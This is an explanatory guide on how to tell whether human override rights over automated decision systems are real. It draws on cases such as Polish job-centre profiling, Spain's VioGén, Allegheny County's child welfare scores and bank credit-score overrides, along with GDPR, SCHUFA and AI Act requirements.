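# Human override rights that are kept but rarely used: how to tell whether people still control an automated system

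## What it means to keep an override right and rarely use it

An override right is a person's recognised power to replace or stop what an automated system has decided or is about to do. Loan officers have this right over credit scores, pilots over autopilots, and caseworkers over the programs that sort benefit claimants. Many of them rarely use it, which may be because the system works well or because nobody looks at its output any more. People who buy, audit, regulate or manage the system need a way to tell which explanation is right.

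Polish job centres are a well-documented case of an override right that was rarely used. From 2014 to 2019, their staff used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. A caseworker entered answers from an interview, and the software computed a score and recommended a profile. The caseworker could change the profile but had to justify doing so, while accepting it required no justification. Staff changed fewer than 4 profiles in 100.

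The 4% doesn't necessarily mean that staff agreed with the program. An official evaluation, cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), found that 44% of job centre staff thought the program useless in their everyday work. Some treated the computer as the ultimate decision maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Some also chose their entries to get the profile they wanted, which overrules the program but isn't counted as a changed profile. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. In some offices, managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

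### Overrides and authority

An *override* is a human decision that replaces or stops what the automated system decided or was about to do. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of occasions on which an override was possible. Anyone who quotes a rate should also state the number of occasions, because it is easy to get wrong. Spanish police, for example, use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer violence again, and officers can raise the score by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, which gives an override rate of about 5% of all cases. If officers could only raise scores, however, they could not override those already at the top level, and excluding those cases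 would make the rate slightly higher.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Using a formal model of bosses and subordinates, they argue that a boss who can always reverse a subordinate will often hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things. A boss who knows little about the matter approves the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, and an overloaded boss ends up endorsing many poor proposals.

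The same reasoning applies to a caseworker and a scoring program, but a scoring formula has no aims, so the real authority that the caseworker loses goes to whoever set the formula up. In Poland that was largely the labour ministry. An internal ministry report set the shares the formula should produce, with 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and the developers tuned it to match. Caseworkers had formal authority over each person's profile, but the ministry had most of the real authority over how many people were placed in each. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously, and to design their oversight accordingly.

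Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to disregard, override and stop a high-risk system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads this as requiring that somebody have the power to overrule the system, not merely that a person be present. On this reading, a low override rate is not in itself a breach. Legislators have postponed the duties for one large group of high-risk systems, those in the Act's Annex III, to December 2027. Until then, the paper observes, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

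### Four moments at which people can act

Approval comes before an action, as when an AI coding agent asks permission to delete a file and waits for a person to agree. Intervention comes during the action, as when a pilot disconnects the autopilot. Reversal comes afterwards, as when an official cancels a benefit decision that has already gone out. People can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum order size for a trading program, and leave a machine to enforce them.

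Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sensibly distinguish catching a decision in time from reversing it by whether the person can step in before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. When a batch of decisions waits overnight for a reviewer to release it, the reviewer can still catch a decision in time.

Setting limits in advance has attracted attention because AI agents carry out many steps on their own, faster than anyone can follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to an agent's actions, whether one at a time or in bulk, is structurally limited, and that people should instead specify rules, constraints and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that some software developers already configure an agent's settings and boundaries before handing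 over a task, and also plan with it, watch it work and review the result.

An override rate doesn't measure the control people exercise through limits, because a limit that works produces no overrides. Staff at a trading firm may never step in but still control its program tightly by limiting order sizes. An auditor who counted only interventions would miss the firm's most important control.

### Three explanations of a low rate

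Overrides may be rare because the system is rarely wrong. A reviewer who examines every case carefully will then find little to change. If about 2% of the decisions are bad, an override rate of 2% may be just right.

Overrides may also be rare because the system or its developers have already adjusted to what the reviewer would reject. If developers see loan officers repeatedly turn down the same kind of approval, they will probably change the rule, and the officers will then have less to override. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats such changes as a separate layer, in which people recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system instead of correcting single outputs.

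Rare overrides can also mean that the person no longer checks the system's output. We can include cases where a caseworker sees that a profile is wrong but lets it stand because the manager forbids changes, since the effect on the unemployed person is the same. The remedy in those cases, however, is to change the manager's orders rather than improve training.

No single observation separates all three explanations, but a few together can:

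| Observation | The system is seldom wrong, and the person still checks | The system has adjusted to the person | The person no longer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone independent re-examines a sample of accepted decisions | Few errors | Few errors of the kind this person rejects | About as many errors as the system makes |
| A new fault enters the system | Overrides rise | Overrides rise until the makers respond | Overrides stay flat |
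| The organisation withdraws the override right | Little changes at first | The system drifts towards what the person used to reject | Little changes |

Real cases can be mixtures. If makers train a system on past approvals that reviewers gave without looking, the system adjusts to whatever they let through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn of this kind of feedback loop, in which training reinforces poor oversight.

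Ordinary records seldom contain the evidence the table calls for. A log may show the same entry for an approval after ten minutes of reading as for one after half a second. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), on measuring how companies use AI, concludes that an instrument that can't distinguish real approvals from skipped reviews can't distinguish warranted trust from rubber-stamping. A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight is working either, since people can override good decisions as well as bad ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering rejection and correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent, and a close review of individual cases.

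Bad outcomes are weaker evidence of lost human control than they seem. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that officers still accepted about 95% of VioGén's scores. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, 55 of the victims had a score of negligible or low risk. These terrible failures of prediction do not show how many of the 55 an attentive officer could have recognised as being in greater danger from the evidence at hand, or how many other errors officers did catch. A low score also never meant no risk. According to Spain's Interior Ministry, 14% of the women at "low" risk reported harm again.

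Better evidence came by accident from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on a child welfare hotline there decide which calls to send for investigation, and from August 2016 a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, which a worker could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Then a glitch fed the program wrong inputs, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recomputed the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected scores.

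The workers did not follow the screen blindly. They declined to investigate 34% of all cases marked mandatory, but 43% of those marked only because of the glitch. The 34% includes the faulty marks, so the rate for correctly marked cases was below 34%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

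A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have computed, whether or not it was accurate about the child. Still, when investigators visited the families whose displayed score in that middle range was too low, they opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the rest. The staff who could override the program rejected a third of its strongest recommendations, so they did not use the right rarely, and the result is weak evidence about Polish caseworkers or Spanish police. The same method can be used there, comparing how often people override the system when it is wrong with how often they override it when it is right.

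### Why people stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no flag, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly lowered the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. The Polish rule that only a change needed a justification similarly made overriding more work than accepting.

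Some evidence points the other way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the participants gave their own answers before seeing the machine's, whereas an office reviewer usually sees the machine's answer first. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which seeing it first makes people more likely to agree. The 2026 experiment also left out errors of omission. It is a good reason not to assume automation bias in every reviewer, but a rather poor guide to how someone who approves hundreds of files a week will behave.

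*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how long periods of routine affect the people who oversee automated process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes noticing that something has gone wrong and taking over, which are the hard parts of the job, and the operator now gets almost no practice at them. Manual skill decays without use, so a once experienced operator may be a beginner again when the alarm sounds. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. On manual plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but in an emergency there is no time for this.

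Bainbridge also drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Checking the machine's decisions is even harder, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" when the computer was installed because it decides better than the operator. In that case, the operator cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

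When an automated system is seldom wrong, people have little reason to check it and get little practice in correcting it. A low override rate that at first reflected the system's quality can therefore come to reflect people's neglect, even if the rate stays the same. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and the half-hour limit applies to people who watch displays, not people who open one file after another. Later cases from aviation fit her argument. SKYbrary's safety guide *Cockpit Automation* describes pilots who always use the autothrottle, which controls engine power, and lose the habit of checking their speed. When it disengages, they can miss even large deviations, as happened on a Boeing 737 at Amsterdam in 2009. Such cases make the Allegheny result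 look more fragile. The call workers there had learnt to judge cases before the program was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started afterwards would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the plants of her day, which she thought were relying on the skills of former manual operators.

### The order of an assessment

An assessor should begin with the purpose of the human control, because a right meant for everyday errors ought to produce overrides, while a right meant for emergencies may go unused for years. The assessor should then count how many overrides occurred, out of how many occasions, and at which of the four moments. The count means little unless it is compared with the rate an attentive person would produce, given how often the system errs. The assessor can tell whether the actual person is attentive by checking what that person does when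 the system is wrong.

Even a careful reviewer will record few overrides if the system's makers have learnt what the reviewer will reject, so the assessor also has to look for how the right affects the system when nobody is using it. Finally, the assessor has to check whether people have the time, information and standing they need to say no. Polish caseworkers had the right to change any profile, but many had too little time, information and standing to use it.

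## Establishing what the human control is for

A human control can serve one purpose well and another not at all, so the assessor needs to know why someone wanted a person in charge. The reason is often in a procurement document, a risk assessment or a sales brochure. If it isn't, the assessor can ask who would object if the organisation removed the person. The person probably catches errors if the engineers would object, but probably serves some other purpose if only the sales staff or the lawyers would.

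In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles for a person in an automated process, including correcting the system, providing accountability and adding friction. They note that more than forty US government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions, but that regulators often add the person carelessly. They call one form of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker adds a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, without considering the new problems that the combination creates. They advise regulators to say which role the person has, and an assessor can ask a buyer or a manager to do the same.

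Four purposes cover most cases: catching errors, reassuring people, having someone to hold responsible, and complying with the law.

### Catching errors

If the person is there to catch errors, decisions should be better with the person than without. Depending on the system, an error may be a plainly wrong output, a sound rule applied to an unusual case it doesn't fit, or bias against a group. An independent second review of a random sample will find plain errors, but a small sample may contain no unusual cases, and bias shows up only when someone compares groups.

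Neither a written procedure nor a large number of overrides is evidence that a person catches errors. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering customers personal loans as an investment. The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans to predict defaults. They then asked 27 experienced bankers to assess ten loans each, before and after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers had the final say on whether to recommend each loan and earned money for correct recommendations.

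The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases, so they were not rubber-stamping. But their recommendations were correct about 3 percentage points less often than the model's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever the two disagreed, one of them was right. In every 100 cases, therefore, the bankers corrected the model about 13 or 14 times and replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one about 16 or 17 times. With so few bankers, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

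### Reassuring people

Having a person in charge can also make others willing to use a system. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own are bigger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its output.

In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real school pupils on a maths test. They could use a statistical model's predictions, which the researchers truthfully told them were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged, and only 32% chose the model. The share was 76% in a group that could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% in a group that could replace any 10 of the 20.

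The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how far they could adjust the model's predictions. Without a right to adjust, 47% chose the model. When people could adjust by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, and these three did not differ significantly. On average, those allowed 10 percentiles moved a prediction by 5, and those allowed 2 moved it by 1.33. A change of 2 percentiles is very little control over a model that is typically off by 17.5, but being allowed to make it was enough to increase people's willingness to use the model.

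A third experiment, with 818 people, looked at what happens after some experience. Participants who could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them without limit. When everyone then chose a method for a second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model let it decide alone, compared with 12% of those who had not. Having an override right may therefore make people more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people in the group without the right had made no predictions of their own, so they had not found out how bad they were at predicting, which could also explain the difference.

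This kind of reassurance can be useful. In the first two experiments, people with a right to adjust made smaller errors on average, because more of them relied on the model. Their adjustments often made the model's predictions worse, but they would have done even worse without the model. But the participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers playing for small bonuses, and professionals with reputations to protect may care more about how much they can change. The experiments also did not test limits below 2 percentiles, and people may notice that the right is worthless if the limit is small enough.

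An assessor can't conclude that staff have much control just because they are satisfied. A vendor that let staff change a score by a trivial amount might get equally good satisfaction ratings as one that gave them a real veto.

Yang and colleagues found that a human's involvement can also reassure people who have no override right. In the second part of the savings-bank study, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, with 100 euros for each. They then received advice and decided again. The researchers randomly told customers that the advice came from an AI system, a banker who had worked with AI, or a banker. The last two groups got the same advice and differed only in whether they were told about the AI.

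Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice from a banker with AI than advice from AI alone. This estimate adjusts for differences in the advice, which was identical on only four loans. On those four, 79% of final decisions matched the advice when a banker was involved and 68% when none was. The banker's involvement did not make the advice more accurate, since seven of the ten recommendations were right either way. Customers followed a banker's advice about equally whether or not they knew about the AI, so they did not seem to think that a banker and an AI system together must know more than a banker alone. The effect was concentrated in the riskier loans. After a further online experiment, in which both kinds of adviser gave the same advice and had the same stated accuracy, the researchers attributed the effect mainly to emotional trust.

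The advice was fairly good, so following it earned these customers more money. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI were unreliable. The customers couldn't see how carefully the banker had considered the AI's assessment, so a banker who passed on every assessment without reading it might have reassured them just as well, although the experiment didn't test this.

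The bank's arrangement would reassure customers, but there is no evidence that it would catch errors. When the purpose of human control is reassurance, the assessor should measure how good the system is without the person, because the person's presence will tend to make people trust the system more whether or not it is good. If the bank tells customers that a banker checks the advice, it has also promised to correct errors, and the assessor should test whether it does.

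### Having someone to hold responsible

Sometimes an organisation wants a person in charge so that somebody will answer for what goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this can be unfair to the person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she says, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

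One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room's design had misled the operators, and for weeks managers had put off dealing with a clogged pipe that helped cause the accident.

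Elish tells a similar story about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

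She traces part of the problem to the rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

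One can reply that the operators in these cases had some control and used it badly. The Three Mile Island operators turned off pumps that were working correctly, and Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Somebody also has to answer for an accident, since a machine can't, and a person who expects to do so may watch the system more carefully. Operators don't always take the blame, either. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators had no way of knowing about the fault, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software.

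The reply shows that operators can deserve part of the blame, which Elish doesn't deny, but it doesn't answer her main complaint that they get more blame than their share of control justifies. She chose a few famous accidents and studied how the press and official reports described them, mainly in the United States. That can show how operators come to be blamed, but not how often this happens or how courts divide liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law should recognise how effective different arrangements of human oversight are and assign responsibility accordingly, since many failures of these arrangements are outside the human's control.

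An assessor can easily check that a responsible person exists by looking at a job description or an organisation chart. To find out whether it is fair to hold that person responsible, the assessor should list the main ways the system could fail and ask, for each, what the person would see, how long they would have to act, and what they could do. If they would see no sign of a failure, responsibility for it belongs with someone who could have prevented it, such as the designer or the manager who set the staffing level.

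### Complying with the law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

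A human can help an organisation comply in two ways. Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part in making it. When a decision is automated, having a person review it afterwards on request is one of the safeguards that make it lawful.

The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), usually called *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the information behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but kept the details secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

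The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If only the lender's final step counted as a decision, the court reasoned, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from the agency, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. So SCHUFA's scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies.

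The judgment depends on what lenders do with a low score. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, a factual finding makes the score a decision. The legal news service Law360 interprets the judgment broadly. Its article *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says that humans at the banks may have been involved, but they followed the scores almost every time. An assessor can check this by counting how many applicants with insufficient scores the lender still approved. The lender's overall override rate would be misleading because it includes all the applicants with good scores.

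The court did not say how many exceptions would show that a lender was not following the score in almost all cases, so it is unclear whether approving one low-scoring applicant in ten would be enough. The court also did not ask why the lenders followed the score. The SCHUFA test is based on what lenders do in practice, but it measures how much the score affects their decisions, not whether anyone is paying attention.

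The EU's data protection regulators advised in joint guidelines in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber's staff had taken part in the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

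The law is vaguer about the review that people can ask for after an automated decision. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* says there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of this review. An organisation can largely comply by publishing a contact address and having a procedure for handling complaints. To find out whether the right has any practical effect, an assessor should ask how many people used it and how many decisions changed as a result.

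Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals mainly with how a high-risk system is built. The people who oversee the system must be able to overrule and stop it, understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Financial-market rules similarly require trading firms to have a kill switch, which stops an automated system at once, whether or not they ever use it.

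The postponement of the Annex III duties covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, but did not change what the human oversight duties require. Other high-risk systems, mainly those built into products that EU safety law already covers, have until August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay only gives the EU more time. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout, so the delay doesn't exempt lenders from its requirements on human involvement.

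The legal tests differ in how much an assessor can settle from documents:

| Legal test | What the assessor has to establish | Practice or paper? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, human involvement before the decision | A competent person with authority really influences the result | Practice |
| SCHUFA | Lenders refuse almost everyone with an insufficient score | Practice |
| GDPR Article 22, human intervention on request | People can get a human to look at their case again | Largely paper, until someone uses the right |
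| AI Act, Article 14 | The system lets people understand, override and stop it | Design and documents, plus a trial of the controls |
| AI Act, duty to assign oversight | The people in charge have competence, training and authority | Partly paper, but a manager who forbids overrides can make the authority worthless |
| US rule on the pilot in command | Someone holds the position | Paper |

A system can satisfy Article 14 without anyone ever overriding it, so a buyer who also wants the person to catch errors will need to ask for more in the contract. The contract should at least require the supplier to record every override and every occasion when one was possible.

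## Counting overrides: loan officers and credit scores

Overrides are easier to count in lending than in most fields, because a credit score and a cut-off give a definite recommendation that the loan officer either follows or doesn't. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency that insures bank deposits and supervises banks, tells its examiners how to calculate override rates. These rates are harder to interpret than to calculate, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether overrides improve lending.

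### From score to decision

A lender collects facts about the applicant from the application form and a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing. A scoring model gives points for each fact, such as time with the current employer or past late payments, and adds them up. In most systems a higher score means a lower risk. The score only ranks applicants, so the lender also needs an *odds chart*, which estimates from past loans what share of borrowers at each score will fail to repay.

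Managers then choose a cut-off score. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* explains that a lower cut-off brings in more customers but also more bad loans. Suppose that 1 in 20 borrowers with a score of 640 fails to repay, and that the bank would lose money if the share were any higher. The bank would set the cut-off at 640, and the system would recommend approving applicants who score 640 or more and refusing the rest. Some banks add rules about particular facts, such as a past bankruptcy. At others, a person judges each case with a score near the cut-off.

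The loan officer makes the final decision and should record a reason, usually as a code, for any departure from the recommendation. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* lists three common types of override. An informational override relies on a fact the model didn't have, such as the applicant losing a job last week. A policy override follows a special rule that managers have set for certain applications. An intuitional override replaces the score with somebody's judgement.

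An assessor should count the three types separately. Managers decide on policy overrides and officers only carry them out, so a bank may record many overrides while its officers have almost no authority of their own. The assessor should also check that the file contains new information whenever an override is coded that way, because an officer with a hunch can easily pick that code.

### Two rates and their denominators

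A *low-side override* is the approval of an applicant whom the score would refuse, and a *high-side override* is the refusal of an applicant whom the score would approve. The FDIC gives each its own denominator. Suppose that a lender receives 1,000 applications, of which 700 score at or above the cut-off and 300 below it. The officers approve 15 of the 300 and refuse 14 of the 700:

| Rate | Overrides | Divided by | Result |
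|---|---|---|---|
| Low-side | 15 approvals | 300 applicants below the cut-off | 5% |
| High-side | 14 refusals | 700 applicants at or above the cut-off | 2% |
| Overall | 29 overrides | 1,000 applicants | 2.9% |

Lenders with the same overall override rate can treat low scorers differently. A second lender whose officers refused 29 high scorers and never approved a low scorer would also have an overall rate of 2.9%, but a low score there would always mean refusal. Only the low-side rate shows this, so it is the relevant rate under the SCHUFA judgment.

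Even the low-side rate depends on which applicants the lender includes. Many banks let the system refuse the lowest scorers automatically. If it turned away 200 of the 300 low scorers before any officer saw them, the officers overrode 15 of the 100 refusals that reached them, or 15%. The 5% is still a low scorer's chance of approval, but anyone judging the officers needs the 15%, because the officers could not have overridden the other 200 refusals.

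Sometimes the total number of cases needed to calculate an override rate is no longer available. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese lender to small businesses approved in 2024. An AI model recommended approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved.

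The 61% is a share of approved loans, not of the model's refusals that the officers considered. Privacy rules prevented the company from keeping data on rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate its low-side rate. The 61% amounts to about 11,260 loans, so the low-side rate would be 50% if the officers agreed with the model on another 11,260 refusals, but only about 10% if they agreed with it on 100,000. High-side overrides were rare, according to the company.

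Even so, the officers at this lender clearly had real authority. On average they lent 27% more than the model recommended, at an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and for about 25 months instead of 17. Managers wanted them to influence lending decisions. The company had let the AI system decide alone from 2021 until mid-2023, when it brought officers back. A new cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and the company wanted to reach small businesses that a model might not understand.

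A lender's override rate can also fall without any officer behaving differently. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 640 to 630, an applicant who scores 635 and would have been approved by override becomes an ordinary approval. The change may correct a cut-off that was too strict, or it may be a way to hide a high override rate. The FDIC tells examiners to look at how a bank's risk changes when managers revise a policy because of many exceptions. Anyone comparing override rates from two years therefore needs to know the cut-off in each.

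### Why examiners distrust frequent overrides

US bank examiners worry mostly about too many overrides. A bank sets its cut-off score to keep losses at a level it can afford. Each low-side override approves an applicant below that score, whose risk on the odds chart is higher than the bank chose to accept. The FDIC says a high volume of overrides "is equivalent to having no cut-off score", but it accepts that a temporary rise can be justified, for example while staff are learning to trust a new system.

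Overrides also make it harder to tell whether the score works, because officers don't approve low scorers at random. If they choose well, the low scorers who get loans will repay better than low scorers in general would have, and the score will look too harsh. If they choose badly, it will look too lenient. Either way, the bank learns less about the applicants for whom it relies most on the score. The FDIC warns that such judgements can seriously compromise a model's results and later checks on it.

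The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had the same concern a decade earlier. Its *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scores that OCC examiners had found. It tells managers to review how overridden loans perform, but doesn't forbid overrides.

Frequent overrides may also mean that the score leaves out something important. Michael LaCour-Little, then at Wells Fargo Home Mortgage, makes this point in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of short statements by bankers, academics and campaigners. He proposes redeveloping the score. That seems better than telling officers to stop overriding it, because officers who keep correcting the same omission are giving the bank useful information.

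Overrides can also lead to discrimination, because an officer may make an exception for only one of two applicants with the same data and therefore the same score. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, the researcher Dan Immergluck cites the case of Deposit Guaranty, a lender that the US Justice Department accused of favouring non-minority applicants in its overrides. The case was settled. US law prohibits such differences in treatment even if the lender makes few overrides.

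A low overall rate doesn't rule this out. Suppose the 300 low scorers in the earlier example were 200 white and 100 minority applicants, and 14 of the 15 overrides went to white applicants. The low-side rate would be 7% for white applicants, 1% for minority applicants and 5% overall. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as one group's scores being much further below the cut-off, so an auditor would need to compare applicants with similar scores and files.

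Immergluck also describes how overrides can go missing from a lender's records. Brokers bring many mortgage applications to lenders, and a lender can let the brokers decide who deserves an exception. The lender may then record few overrides or none, although the brokers are still making them. Immergluck wants regulators to hold lenders liable for discrimination by their brokers, and to examine whole groups of companies instead of one bank at a time.

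Several contributors suggest closer control of who may override. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, which campaigns for lending in poorer communities, would let only a few senior people override, under clear rules and with the reasons recorded in every file. At Fifth Third Bank, a committee met weekly to review every mortgage refusal to a minority applicant. Such arrangements probably make exceptions more consistent, but they also take the decision away from the officer who has spoken to the applicant. An assessor who finds that loan officers never override could also check whether a committee does.

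Some people in the trade quote 10% as a ceiling on overrides, but the FDIC's guidance on overrides gives no percentage, and the figure is best treated as lore. It is also nearly meaningless without a denominator. For the lender with 1,000 applications, 10% of the 300 low scorers would be 30 approvals, while 10% of all applicants would be 100, or a third of everyone below the cut-off.

Examiners treat a very low number of exceptions as a possible warning about a bank's lending policy, rather than about its officers' judgement. The FDIC says the policy may be too general to set clear limits, so that almost any loan complies. It defines exceptions as features of *approved* loans that break the bank's rules, so an officer who wrongly turns down a good applicant because of a low score creates none. The guidance is designed to protect banks from bad loans, so its idea of a healthy rate is not a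 suitable test of whether officers still exercise judgement, though its definitions are useful for studying that question.

### The case for discretion

Some facts are too rare or too personal for a model to use. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, gives the example of a person who missed payments during a documented illness and has since recovered. The late payments lower this person's score just as they would anyone else's. An officer can see that the cause is gone, but a model would need many similar cases to learn how much that matters.

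Longhofer thinks "override" is the wrong word for most decisions about mortgages. A mortgage model, he says, sorts applications into Yes, No and Maybe. Lenders approve almost all of the first group and refuse the second, which is usually small because applicants with no chance rarely finish applying. An underwriter, who assesses the risk of a loan, has to decide the large group of Maybes. The model made no decision on these, so the underwriter has nothing to override. The word does fit credit cards, where the score may be the only factor and departures from the cut-off are fairly infrequent.

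How a lender interprets a Maybe makes a big difference to its override count. Suppose a mortgage lender's model puts 400 of 1,000 applications in the Maybe group and its underwriters approve 300 of those. The lender will report 300 low-side overrides if it treats a Maybe as a refusal, but none if it treats a Maybe as a request for a human decision. The underwriters have the same authority either way. Before comparing two lenders, an assessor needs to find out what each one's system recommends and which decisions it leaves to people.

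Longhofer also addresses the worry that human review can hide discrimination. He accepts that it can, but points out that this was already true when people assessed every application by hand. He argues that lower-income and minority applicants more often have unusual files that a model can't assess properly, so they would suffer most if lenders abolished human review and refused all the Maybes. If lenders instead approved more Maybes automatically, losses would rise, raising mortgage prices and again hurting people with less money.

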